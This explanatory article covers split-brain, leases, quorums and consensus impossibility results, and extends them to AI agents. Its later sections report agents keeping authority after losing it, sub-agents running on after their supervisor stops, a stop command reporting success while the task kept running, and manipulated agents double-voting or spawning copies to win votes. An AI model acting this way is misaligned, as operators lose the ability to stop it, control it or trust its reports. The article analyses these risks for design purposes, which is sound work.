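# Split-brain, leases and fencing: keeping two cut-off nodes or AI agents from both acting as leader

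## How two nodes come to believe that each is in charge

Split-brain is a failure in which two or more computers in a group act as the group's leader at the same time. Companies run important services on groups of computers so that the service survives the loss of any one of them. This precaution makes split-brain possible, because computers set up to replace a dead leader will also replace a live one that they cannot reach. *Consistency in a Partitioned Network* (Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen, 1984) already surveyed a range of strategies for databases on a broken network. Experienced operators still run into the problem. *Leader Election* (Medworth, 2025), a Google engineer's talk on the pitfalls of having a leader, drew on a serious outage of a Google service "which we thought was doing everything right".

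A node is one computer, or one running program, in a group that works together by sending data, called messages, over a network. Nodes have little other information to act on. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* describe the basic theoretical model, in which a node has no clock and its behaviour can depend only on the messages it has received.

Some work goes wrong if two nodes do it at once, so many groups have a leader, the only node allowed to do that work at a given time. The work usually involves a protected resource, a disk, database or service that only the current leader may change. The leader sends the other nodes heartbeats, short messages at a fixed interval that show it is still running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set period, called the timeout, the other nodes treat the leader as dead and start a failover, which gives the leader's role to another node.

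### What silence can mean

Heartbeats can stop arriving because the leader has died, because it has stalled, or because they were lost or delayed on the way. In 1996 Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, traced some of the best-known impossibility results in the field to the difficulty of telling a crashed process from one that is only "very slow". They sketched a detector that adjusts after its errors. Every process regularly sends the others an "is-alive" message. A process that waits too long for one puts the sender on a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, it removes the sender from the list and lengthens the timeout. This helps in practice, but it cannot rule out further errors, because their model sets no upper limit on how long a message may take. A longer timeout also means a longer wait for a new leader when the old one really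 has died.

Pauses are more common than one might expect. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking scheme called Redlock, notes that a program may stop while its language runtime reclaims memory (occasionally for minutes), while it waits for data from a disk, or when someone accidentally sends it a suspend signal. When it resumes, it carries on from the next instruction as though no time had passed. The network can also delay messages. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software-hosting company GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive, long enough for a healthy node's heartbeat to arrive after the failover. He calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong", because the silent node may only be paused or its messages delayed.

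A partition leaves nodes running but unable to exchange messages with some of the others. The cluster-software maker Veritas warns that broken links between two machines produce the same symptoms as a dead machine, so each machine concludes that the other has failed. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used systems. Complete partitions, which split the group in two, caused 69% of them. Another 29% came from partial partitions, where two sets of nodes cannot reach each other but a third set can reach both. The remaining 2% involved links that carried traffic in only one direction, which can make a heartbeat misleading. In one of those cases, a storage node could send heartbeats but not receive requests, and the system kept counting it as healthy.

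### Five nodes and one payments database

Suppose five nodes, A to E, run a payments service on one shared database, which is the protected resource. A is the leader in epoch 7. An epoch is a number that rises by one with each new leader, and some systems call it a term or a generation. A network switch fails. A and B can still exchange messages with each other, as can C, D and E, but the two groups can't communicate. All five nodes can still reach the database, and customers can still reach every node. This is what Alquraan and colleagues call a partial partition, with the database as the party that both sides can reach.

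C, D and E receive no heartbeat from A. After a ten-second timeout, C proposes itself as leader, and D and E vote for it. With three votes out of five, C becomes leader in epoch 8. No message about the vote can reach A. A still gets replies from B but receives nothing from the other three nodes, which is also what would happen if those three had crashed. The record in A's memory still reads "leader, epoch 7". When engineers write that a node "believes" it is the leader, they mean that it holds a record like this one. A is now a stale leader, which means that the group has replaced it but its own record has not been updated.

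A joint account in the database holds 100. Its two owners each ask to withdraw 100 at about the same moment. One request reaches A and the other reaches C.

| Second | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Partition begins; A leads in epoch 7 | Heartbeats from A stop arriving |
| 10 | A still runs as leader | Timeout ends; C asks for votes |
| 11 | A still runs as leader | C becomes leader in epoch 8 |
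| 12 | A reads the balance: 100 | C reads the balance: 100 |
| 13 | A orders a payment of 100 | C orders a payment of 100 |
| 14 | A writes the new balance: 0 | C writes the new balance: 0 |

The balance ends at 0, as it would after a single withdrawal, but 200 has left the bank. Neither node made an error in its own steps. With one leader, the account would already have been empty when the second request was handled, and the service's designers left the three steps unguarded because they assumed there would be only one leader. Kleppmann shows the same interleaving with a file in shared storage, where two programs each read the file, change it and write it back, and one of the changes is lost. A payment is worse than a lost change to a file because it is an effect, a change in the outside world, and correcting the database afterwards does not recover the money.

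### What counts as split-brain

Split-brain is the state in which two or more nodes act as leader for the same resource at once. In the example, it begins when A and C are both handling withdrawals, not when the switch fails at second 0. *Split-brain*, a page from the cluster-software company Alteeve, similarly defines it as nodes losing contact and then both trying to take control of shared resources. But Hazelcast's *Network Partitioning*, part of the manual for a data-storage product, uses "split-brain syndrome" as another name for the partition itself.

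A partition and split-brain are different problems, and each can occur without the other. If the switch had cut off only E, A would have kept B, C and D, and E could not have gathered enough votes to replace it, so the partitioned group would still have had one leader. Now suppose the network is sound but A freezes for a minute just after reading the balance. C takes over and pays out the 100. When A resumes, it sends its own payment order, so the group has had two leaders at work without any broken link. According to Hazelcast's manual, a long enough pause can also split a cluster just as a cut cable would, and the suspended node may not notice.

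Split-brain is also different from two replicas (copies of one database) holding different data. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an outage that began when maintenance work cut the link between the company's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. Orchestrator, the program GitHub used to decide which database servers take new writes, had nodes on the West Coast and in a public cloud that formed a majority and moved the leader's role west. The East Coast servers still held a few seconds of writes that they had not copied across, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. By the time engineers understood the situation, the West Coast had taken nearly 40 minutes of new writes. Each copy now lacked writes that the other had, so GitHub could not safely switch back, and its service ran degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. But by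 GitHub's timeline, applications began sending writes west only after the link had returned, so the incident shows that data diverged after a failover, not that both coasts were accepting writes at the same moment. In the payments example, the data agree even though the group had two leaders.

A single leader can also give wrong orders. If A is the only leader and a bug makes it pay the wrong customer, no vote or timeout will help. *Managing Critical State*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, classes incorrect messages caused by a bug or malice separately, as Byzantine failures, and says they take more resources to guard against and are less common.

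Among the 136 failures that Alquraan and colleagues collected, about 40% involved the election of a leader, and in 57% of those, or roughly 31 cases, the flaw was an overlap between the old leader and the new one. The overlap usually happens as in the example. The old leader may in time detect that it has lost the majority and step down, but until then each side has a leader, and the overlap can last as long as the partition does, sometimes hours. These figures are a poor guide to how often a given cluster will split, because the researchers picked tickets that developers had marked as important, left out failures that a plain crash could also cause, and added 32 failures that they had provoked with their own testing tool. The figures do support the claim that the fault is an ordinary one in mature software. It is also easy to miss, since 90% of all the failures produced no error or warning.

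One of their cases can occur without any action by a client. In the data-processing system MapReduce, a manager starts a program to run a job and then loses contact with it, though the program can still reach the machines that do the work. The program finishes and returns its result to the client. The manager, assuming the first program is dead, starts a second, which repeats the whole job and returns another result.

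### Safety and availability

Safety, which means that two leaders never act at once, conflicts here with availability, which means that some node can act. Electing C at second 11 preserved availability by giving customers on C's side a working leader, but it violated safety because A had not stopped. No protocol can guarantee both in every partition, so designers decide which one to give up when the network fails.

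Google describes a database in which each main server copies its data to a secondary in another data centre. If the main server cannot determine the state of its secondary, it takes itself out of service and calls a human. This loses no data but leaves customers waiting, and it tends to happen during large network faults, when the engineers on call are already busy. NVIDIA (2025), in a half-joking post about its storage system AIStore, defends the opposite choice: each isolated group of nodes elects its own leader, gathers the user content it has and resumes work. Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that if the failure detector never stops making mistakes, the processes may never reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones.

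The right choice depends on the action. Kleppmann asks what happens if two nodes do the same work. Availability is worth more if the result is a few cents of wasted computing or a customer getting the same email twice. But duplicate work can also lead to a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug, and the withdrawal of 100 is one of these more serious cases.

### Authority and lost contact for an AI agent

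An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment service or a file system. Suppose A and C are agents, and a coordinating program tells A to handle today's withdrawals, loses contact with it, and gives C the same instruction. Events could then happen in the same order as in the table above. But "leader" and "lost contact" have broader meanings for agents than for database servers.

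An agent's authority can be a credential, which is a secret or signed token that a service accepts as proof of permission. It can also be a task that the agent has claimed from a shared queue so that others leave it alone, or a standing instruction, such as a sentence in the agent's prompt that lets it pay any invoice under 100. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) discusses a stored form of standing instruction, the "Allow Always" rule, which a user sets once and which then covers later actions.

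These forms of authority can stop matching. When the coordinator gives A's task to C, A's credential still works. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for chains of agents, distinguishes the limit of the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. In the example, A's database password works in epoch 8 just as it did in epoch 7, so the limit is unchanged, but A may no longer use any of that authority. A service that checks only the password cannot detect this change.

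A failed link can cut off contact with an agent, just as it can between nodes. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a system for running groups of agents, a background program owns each agent's session and keeps it running when the user's own program disconnects. This suits long jobs, but it means that a user who loses the connection cannot assume the agent has stopped. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) introduces heartbeats for agents. After 2.5 missed intervals, a server must mark the agent "unreachable", and it may treat the agent as offline only after a much longer silence, with 24 hours as the recommended period. The protocol leaves open who owns the agent's task in the meantime. Even an explicit report that a task has stopped can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that its command for stopping a task reported success and removed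 the task from the list while the underlying process kept running.

The coordinator itself may stop running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that starts sub-agents and is then shut down, while the sub-agents keep running with nobody in charge. The paper presents this as a risk, not a recorded incident. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, uses "zombie-agent" to mean an agent that keeps acting on authority from an operator who has since shut down. If someone starts a new supervisor and it assigns the same work again, the old sub-agents are effectively stale leaders.

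The last way to lose contact has no close match among ordinary nodes. A language model chooses its next action from its working text, which contains the instructions, messages and tool results supplied at that step. A notice that A's authority has ended may reach A's machine without entering that text. Prime Agent, for instance, holds messages in a queue until the recipient is active again. The text also has a maximum length. *Quine* (2026), which runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes, lets an agent near that limit restart with an empty conversation. The full history can stay on disk, but the agent gets back only a selection of it. If the selection omits the notice, the restarted agent has its old task and no sign that the task now belongs to C. Santos-Grueiro's experiments vary whether and how an agent can learn of such a change. In some runs the agent receives a notice that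 an approval has changed, in others it can find out only by querying a status tool, and in others it gets no signal.

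## What a node must know before it acts alone

In the payments example, C took over because it had stopped hearing from A, and A kept leading because it had received no order to stop. A better way of interpreting A's silence would not have helped. In a group of two nodes, no rule can guarantee both that the survivor of a crash takes over and that two live nodes never lead at once.

### Three runs that look alike to the nodes

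A run is one possible history of the group from its start. Take two nodes, A and B, and any rule under which the survivor of a crash starts to act as leader after a finite wait, which is T_A if A survives and T_B if B survives.

| Run | A receives from B | B receives from A | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B crashes at the start | Nothing | (B is dead) | A, within T_A |
| A crashes at the start | (A is dead) | Nothing | B, within T_B |
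| Both live, but a partition outlasts T_A and T_B | Nothing | Nothing | A and B |

In the partition, A receives exactly what it receives when B is dead. It runs the same program on the same inputs, so it takes the same steps and acts within T_A. B acts within T_B for the same reason. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works. A longer timeout only means the partition has to last longer before both act, and a second cable only makes partitions rarer.

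*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) applies this argument to groups of any size. The nodes must agree on one value, 0 or 1, even if up to t of them crash. Suppose they are divided into two sets, P and Q, with at most t nodes in each. If all nodes start with 0 and Q is dead, P must settle on 0. If all start with 1 and P is dead, Q must settle on 1. If instead every node is alive, P starts with 0, Q starts with 1, and messages between the sets are delayed until both have decided, then P still settles on 0 and Q on 1, so the nodes disagree. Such a division exists whenever the group has 2t nodes or fewer, so surviving t crashes takes at least 2t + 1 nodes, which means at least three to survive one crash.

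Better clocks do not lower the minimum of 2t + 1, which holds even in a version of Dwork and colleagues' model where all nodes can keep perfectly synchronized local clocks. With a clock, A can measure that B has been silent for ten seconds, but B is silent for ten seconds in both of the runs that A needs to tell apart. Two nodes can do slightly better if they agree beforehand that A's authority ends at a set time unless B renews it. B can then wait for that time and take over safely. But if B crashes, nobody can renew A's authority, and A has to stop too.

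A third node, C, does help. Suppose a node needs one vote besides its own to become leader, and each node votes only once per epoch. If B crashes, A can still get C's vote. If a partition separates A from B and C, only B can get C's vote. A then hears from neither of the other nodes. A single crash could not cause this, so a system designed to survive one crash does not need A to act in this case. The drawback is that after two crashes, the one node still working has to wait.

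### The CAP theorem

In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), and the result became known as the CAP theorem. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), researchers already knew of the trade-off in the 1970s, and others rediscovered it when commercial websites began to spread their machines over long distances.

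The proof depends on exact definitions of the three terms. Consistency means all operations fit into a single order, as if one machine had carried them out one at a time. Availability means every request to a working node eventually gets a response, with no limit on the wait. Partition tolerance means both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

Gilbert and Lynch consider nodes split into two groups, with every message between the groups lost. A stored value starts as v0. In one run, a client writes a new value in the first group, and availability requires the write to finish. In another, nobody writes, and a client reading from the second group must get v0. A third run combines these, with the write finishing before the read begins. The second group receives the same messages as when nobody wrote, so the client again gets v0, which is now out of date. Brewer had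 required only that almost all requests get a response, but Gilbert and Lynch note that this weaker requirement does not change the result when arbitrary failures can occur.

No node crashes in this proof, but the second group cannot detect that a write has happened. In the payments example, the value written is the record of the current leader, and A serves customers using an out-of-date copy of it.

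The theorem also holds if every node has a clock, all clocks run at the same rate, and each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. Without clocks, a service that always responds can't guarantee correct answers even when no messages are lost, because a node can't tell a lost message from a slow one. A node with a clock can conclude that a message was lost if it gets no reply within two message times plus the processing time, and it can then treat its own copy as possibly stale. This means A can tell that it may have been replaced as leader, but not whether it has been.

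Availability is the easier property to give up. Gilbert and Lynch describe a service in which one designated node holds the value and the others forward every request to it. That node is in effect a permanent leader with no failover, so the answers are always correct, but clients who cannot reach it get no answer.

### Two generals and common knowledge

The coordinated attack problem has the opposite requirement, that two parties must act together. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalising it in 1978 and describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. In the version discussed in Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone.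 Their generals start without a plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it in turn. The confirmations never end, even if the messenger gets through every time. Suppose some plan did work after a fixed number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so the plan works without it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, until none are left and B has to attack without ever having heard of the plan. That is impossible, so no such plan exists.

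The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this series. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can attack only when their attack is common knowledge. They also prove that if the network may lose messages, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so even if no messages had arrived. So in any correct plan, nobody ever attacks. This remains true even if the second general is only required to attack eventually.

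Clocks can create common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see one shared clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. For clocks that differ a little, Halpern and Moses define timestamped common knowledge, which means that when a node's own clock reads T, the node knows the fact, knows that the others know it when their clocks read T, and so on. Suppose two nodes' clocks differ by at most δ and every message arrives within ε. A sender whose clock reads t writes on its message that it will arrive by t + ε + δ on both clocks. When each node's clock reaches that time, the node has timestamped common knowledge that the sender sent the message. This requires guaranteed delivery, so nodes cannot arrange it during a partition. But their clocks will still reach a time they agreed on before the link broke, and leases depend on this.

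The generals have to act together, and no number of confirmed messages can make them sure that they will. Leaders have an easier task because they only have to avoid acting together. A node can always safely do nothing, and before it acts it needs to know only that the other is not acting. One unconfirmed message can be enough for this. Suppose B sends A permission to lead until noon and never learns whether the message arrived. If A obeys the limit and their clocks agree, B can safely take over at noon, because A's permission has either ended or never arrived.

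### Knowledge of preconditions

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls the general rule behind this the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a fact must be true whenever a node performs an action, the node must know that fact whenever it performs the action. A node "knows" a fact, in a technical sense that doesn't require a mind, if the fact is true at every point, in every possible run, where the node has the same local information. Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine cannot reach the bank, it has to refuse Alice, even though her balance is large.

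For the payments service, the argument runs as follows.

1. A may order a payment only if no other node is acting as leader.
2. A's local information completely determines whether A orders a payment.
3. Suppose A orders a payment without knowing that no other node is acting. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible run in which A has the same information and another node is acting.
4. By premise 2, A orders the payment in that run too.
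5. That run violates premise 1. So if the service obeys premise 1 in every possible run, A orders payments only when it knows that no other node is acting.

Step 3 only applies the definition, so rejecting the conclusion means rejecting premise 1 or premise 2. Premise 1 is a design choice, and some services can do without it. Premise 2 is less certain than it looks. Moses calls an action that satisfies it a "conscious action" and says that his theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems, though variants of it do. Timing matters because the leader that freezes in the middle of a withdrawal had the required knowledge when it read the balance but no longer had it when it sent the order.

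Premise 2 also holds for an AI agent, even though a language model can respond to the same text in different ways, if the agent's history includes the model's random draws. Halpern and Moses count a program's random draws this way, so that its history determines its choice. It is harder to decide what belongs to the agent's local information. Moses's rule of thumb is to include whatever the agent may use in choosing its actions. For example, a notice that someone has revoked the agent's authority early may be waiting in a queue outside the model's working text. It counts as local information only if the software that carries out the model's tool calls reads the queue and can block a call.

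What a node knows also depends on which runs are possible. If a network always delivers messages in one time step, a sender knows after that step that its message has arrived. If the network sometimes loses messages, the sender doesn't know this, even though it has the same information. Moses also draws on a 1986 result by Chandy and Misra, which implies that in an asynchronous system one node can reliably act after another only if a chain of messages leads from the earlier actor to the later one. A handover needs such a chain because C should start after A has stopped, but a partition can break every chain between them. A safeguard against split-brain therefore needs something besides messages, such as a clock or a power switch, and an assumption about how it behaves.

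### How the devices meet the condition

The devices in the following sections differ in what prevents two leaders from doing harm.

| Device | What prevents the conflict | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | No other node can win a majority in the same epoch | Nodes keep to their votes, and the action itself needs a majority |
| Lease | The old leader's time has run out | Clocks run at nearly the same rate, and the old leader stops on time |
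| Forcible shutdown | An outside device confirms that the old leader is off | The confirmation is correct |
| Fencing token | The protected resource refuses requests with an older epoch number | Every harmful action passes through a resource that checks |
| Divided authority | Each node uses only its own share | The shares do not overlap |

The condition on majority votes matters in the payments example because A can send a payment order to the database without any votes. C's three votes show that nobody else can win epoch 8, but not that A has stopped. C can know that with a lease or a confirmed shutdown. Fencing leaves the decision to the resource, so A may send an order without knowing it has been replaced, and the database rejects the order. Dividing authority removes premise 1. If A may pay out 50 of the joint account's 100 and C the other 50, both can act at once without overdrawing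 the account.

This sorting is just a way to organize the devices. Moses's proof does not show that there are only five ways to satisfy the principle, and the rows overlap in practice, since a majority can also grant a lease.

### Acting on high probability

An engineer may object that no real node knows anything in this strict sense, since clocks drift and power switches send false confirmations, yet useful systems run anyway. Halpern and Moses similarly show that, strictly speaking, practical systems can never gain new common knowledge, because some uncertainty about timing always remains, yet such systems coordinate every day. Part of their answer is that most tasks need something weaker. For example, they accept that under suitable assumptions about message delivery, the generals can have a plan in which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too. They also allow nodes to act as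 if they had common knowledge, provided that no node will ever receive information that contradicts it. This second allowance is little help with split-brain, because A may receive nothing that contradicts its record that it leads until the link returns, and by then the second 100 has left the bank.

*Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) works out what remains of the principle if the required fact need only be true with probability p when the node acts. The node must have confidence of at least p′ on at least a fraction p′ of the occasions when it acts, where p′ = 1 − √(1 − p), though it may reach confidence p only very rarely. For p = 99%, p′ is 90%. If a node were less than 90% sure on more than a tenth of its payments, more than a tenth of those payments would break the rule, which is over 1% of all payments. To limit errors to one in a million, p′ has to be 99.9%. Accepting some risk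 therefore weakens the requirement, but the node still needs good evidence about the other node.

A timeout is often weaker evidence that a node is dead than engineers might expect. Even though partitions are rare, the decision to take over depends on the probability that A is dead given that it has been silent for ten seconds. Suppose that A crashes once a month, and that once a year a partition or a long pause silences it for more than ten seconds while it is still alive. One silence in thirteen is then a false alarm, so a node that takes over after every silence is wrong about 8% of the time. Each mistaken takeover also affects every payment that the two leaders make until the overlap ends. For payments, C's takeover has to rest on an assumption that fails far less often than that.

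## Majority votes, and what they leave unsolved

In the payments example, C became leader with three votes out of five. Any two sets of three nodes drawn from the same five share at least one node, and that node votes only once per epoch, so two candidates cannot both win in the same epoch. Engineers call a set of nodes a quorum if it is large enough that any two such sets share a member. The usual quorum is a majority, meaning more than half of all the nodes in the group, including dead and unreachable ones.

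### Why an epoch has at most one leader

Any two majorities of the same n nodes share at least one node, because each has more than n/2 members and their sizes add up to more than n. More exactly, two quorums of size q share at least 2q − n nodes, which is 1 when n is 5 and q is 3.

When each node votes at most once per epoch, no epoch can have two leaders. If A and C both won epoch 8, each would have votes from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one node, so that node would have voted twice in epoch 8, which the rule forbids. An epoch can still have no leader if the votes are too scattered for any node to win a majority.

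The proof doesn't depend on clocks or message delays, so it holds during any partition. It does assume that nodes remember their votes and agree on who belongs to the group. A node must write each vote to disk before sending it, so that it still has a record of the vote if it crashes and restarts. If one side counts a majority of five nodes while the other counts a majority of two, the two majorities might not overlap.

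The shared node also protects data. If a leader confirms a write to the client only after a majority has stored it, the winner of any later election must get a vote from at least one node that holds the write. In Raft, a widely used protocol for electing leaders and copying their data, a node does not vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than its own, so every winner holds all the confirmed writes.

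### Even splits, witnesses and weighted votes

| Nodes | Majority | Crashes survived | Most even split | Who can lead after that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/1 | Nobody |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/1 | The side with two |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/2 | Nobody |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | The side with three |

A group of four nodes survives one crash, as a group of three does, but it can also split into two pairs and then has no leader until the link returns. This is why designers prefer odd numbers. In a group of two, a majority is both nodes, so any crash stops the service. Many two-node clusters therefore add a way for one node to cut the other's power.

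Another remedy is a witness (also called a tie-breaker or arbiter), a small node that votes but stores no data and can't lead. A company with a database server in each of two data centres can put a witness in a third location. If it put the witness in the first data centre instead, losing that building would take away two of the three votes.

A witness can cause trouble in a partial partition. Alquraan and colleagues describe a case in the database MongoDB where the link between two servers, A and B, has failed but an arbiter can still reach both. B stops receiving A's heartbeats, calls an election and wins with the arbiter's vote. The arbiter then signals A to step down. A receives no heartbeats from B, so after missing three it calls another election and wins, and the arbiter signals B to step down. A and B keep replacing each other as leader until the link is repaired. MongoDB serves no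 clients during an election, so the service is down for much of that time, although no epoch has two leaders.

Nodes can also have different numbers of votes, as David Gifford proposed in 1979 for copies of a file. The proof still holds, because two sets that each hold more than half of the votes must share a node. If A has two votes in the group of four and the others have one each, a majority is three of the five votes. After a 2/2 split, A's side can lead. If A crashes, the other three nodes still have the three votes they need. In a group of two, an extra vote for A lets A carry on after B crashes, but B can never carry on without A.

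Gifford also set separate vote requirements for reads and writes. If a read needs r votes, a write needs w, and r + w is more than the total, every read reaches at least one copy that has the latest write. With five one-vote copies, r = 2 and w = 4, a read needs only two copies, but two crashes stop all writes.

### What the old leader can still do

The proof rules out two leaders only within a single epoch. Say A won epoch 7 with votes from A, B and C, and C won epoch 8 with votes from C, D and E. No node voted twice in either epoch. The two majorities share C, but C can't reach A to tell it about the second election.

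As a stale leader, A can't confirm a change to data that the group stores by majority, because it can reach only B, and the other three nodes would refuse a request from epoch 7 anyway. But it can still answer reads from its own copy. Alquraan and colleagues found that cut-off leaders in MongoDB, VoltDB and the Raft-based RethinkDB could not update the data but still answered reads, sometimes with values that were out of date or that the group had never accepted. A leader can prevent this by checking with a majority before each answer, which adds a network round trip to every read.

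Payments are a harder problem, because the bank doesn't check for a majority before it pays. Requiring a majority to record each payment first doesn't rule out duplicates. Suppose A must record "pay withdrawal 51" with a majority before it sends the order. After the partition, A can't record anything new, so it starts no new payments. But A may have recorded withdrawal 51 and then frozen before sending the order. C takes over, finds the entry with no sign of a completed payment, and sends the order. Then A resumes and sends it too. A vote can't stop A from sending an order outside the group, so whatever receives the orders would have to refuse the second one.

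Some systems, such as Hazelcast and VoltDB, instead shorten the overlap by monitoring the network and pausing any nodes in a minority. The pause begins only after those nodes have waited for replies and received none.

### Failures in systems that already used votes

Fifteen of the 25 systems that Alquraan and colleagues studied chose leaders by majority vote, but partitions still affected elections more often than any other part of the systems. The researchers collected 88 failures from public issue trackers and 16 from the reports of Jepsen, a testing project for databases. They provoked another 32 with NEAT, their own tool for cutting and restoring network links. They searched the issue trackers for tickets from 2011 onwards that contained terms such as "network partition" and "split-brain". Two people reviewed each failure independently, and the team reproduced 24 of the failures by hand.

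About 80% of the failures crashed the system or broke one of its guarantees, most often by losing data, though the sample leaves out minor tickets. In 21% of cases the damage outlasted the partition. Cutting off a single node was enough to cause 88% of the failures, and that is more common than a data centre splitting in half. In 64% of cases, the failure required either no client requests during the partition or requests to only one side. These failures could happen even with the minority side closed to clients, which many designers regard as solving the problem.

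In more than half of the election failures, the old and new leaders overlapped, which the proof does not rule out. In about 10 others, a node voted for two candidates, which broke the proof's main condition. Elasticsearch, a search engine, had a bug of this kind in partial partitions, where nodes that could reach both sides followed two leaders at once.

In another 11 or so, the group elected a leader with incomplete data. VoltDB preferred the node with the longest record, MongoDB the one with the latest timestamp and Elasticsearch the one with the lowest identification number. A node can pass any of these tests without having every write that a majority stored, so a node from the minority side could win and make the others erase what the majority had written. The last two cases came from contradictory MongoDB rules. One node vetoed every candidate because it had priority and another did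 so because it had newer data, so no node could win.

RethinkDB had a failure in which two majorities had no node in common. Five servers held copies of the data. A and B lost contact with D and E, while C could reach everyone. D received an administrator's request to reduce the number of copies to two, and removed A, B and C from the group. In Raft, C would have kept its record of this change, but RethinkDB's developers had altered the protocol so that a removed server deletes its record. C then answered A and B as though it still belonged to the old group. D and E were now a majority of the new group of two, and A, B and C were a majority of the old group of five, so each set could accept writes to the same data.

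Alquraan and colleagues report that most developers had not planned for partial partitions, and they traced the majority of these failures to design flaws rather than coding mistakes. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, a follow-up by Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues on 12 systems, found that a partial partition around one node can be enough to cause data loss.

### GitHub's election in October 2018

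The election that led to GitHub's day-long outage was valid. Orchestrator, the program that moved the databases' leaders west during the 43-second break, used Raft among its own nodes, and the nodes outside the cut-off data centre formed a quorum. GitHub concluded that Orchestrator had behaved as configured.

This vote settled which Orchestrator nodes could reorganise the databases, but not what the databases contained. The East Coast servers accepted writes before copying them west, which is how each coast came to hold writes that the other lacked. If the servers had copied every write to one of the other two Orchestrator sites before accepting it, the surviving majority would have had all the writes, but each write would have had to wait for that site's reply.

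The new leaders were also in the west, so applications in the east needed a cross-country round trip for most database calls, which made the site unusable for many people. GitHub chose to keep the western writes and rebuild the eastern copies from backups of several terabytes. All the database leaders were back in the east about 12 hours after the cut. By the time the copies had caught up, over five million notifications to other companies' programs and 80,000 website builds were waiting in queues. GitHub's software dropped about 200,000 of the notifications because they had expired.

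GitHub responded by stopping Orchestrator from moving a database's leader to another region. Waiting a minute before the failover would also have prevented this outage, because the link would have come back first, but then users would be unable to write for a minute after every real crash.

### Voters that may lie

So far, every voter has either followed the rule or stopped responding. An AI agent that uses a language model to cast its votes can break the rule by promising its vote to A in one message and to C in another, either because it has lost track of its first promise or because someone has manipulated it. Such a voter is called Byzantine, meaning that it may send any message to anyone.

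Suppose up to f of the n voters are Byzantine. They may refuse to vote, so a quorum q can be at most n − f if the group must be able to make progress. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n voters. Up to f of those may vote twice, so the overlap must have at least f + 1 members to guarantee an honest one. With q = n − f, the guaranteed overlap is n − 2f, which is at least f + 1 only if n is at least 3f + 1.

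Suppose A, B and C are the only voters, so a quorum is two. If A and C each vote for themselves and B wrongly votes for both in the same epoch, both win. Adding a fourth voter, D, raises the quorum to three, and any two quorums then share at least two voters. B can still vote for both candidates, but each also needs D's vote. D votes only once per epoch, so at most one candidate can win.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the rule in 1980. Anand and Pappas (2026) state in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that exact agreement in a fully connected network requires n to be at least 3f + 1, even when messages are reliable and arrive on time, and that the voters then need at least f + 1 rounds of messages. Signed votes would let A and C prove that B had voted twice, but only if they compared the votes, which they can't do during a partition.

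Protecting against nodes that send false messages makes a service less available. In the five-node payments service, a quorum that tolerates one such node needs four members, because two sets of three might have only the faulty node in common. After the 3/2 split, C's three votes would not have been enough, and the service would have had no new leader. The larger quorum doesn't stop A from acting as leader, because A was validly elected and has not been informed that it has been replaced.

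### One vote per agent

Many AI agents can start further agents, which servers can't easily do. Suppose a group of four agents tolerates one faulty member, and that member starts three copies of itself that register as voters. Four of the seven voters are now faulty, but a group of seven tolerates only two. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Honest agents can also cause voters to be miscounted, for example by starting helpers that only one side of a partition counts as members. The two sides then have majorities of different groups, as RethinkDB's servers did.

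Copies that share an identity cause a different problem. Suppose the coordinating program loses contact with agent A and restarts it on another machine with the same credential. The old copy votes for B in epoch 8 and the new one votes for C, so A has voted twice even though each copy voted only once. A single record of A's votes, which both copies must update before voting, would prevent this. The record must be somewhere both copies can reach, and outside the language model, whose working text may lose it.

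A group of agents therefore needs a fixed list of voters that the agents cannot extend themselves, and not every group has one. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a message board, with roles that nobody had designed. Without an agreed n, a majority of such a group is undefined.

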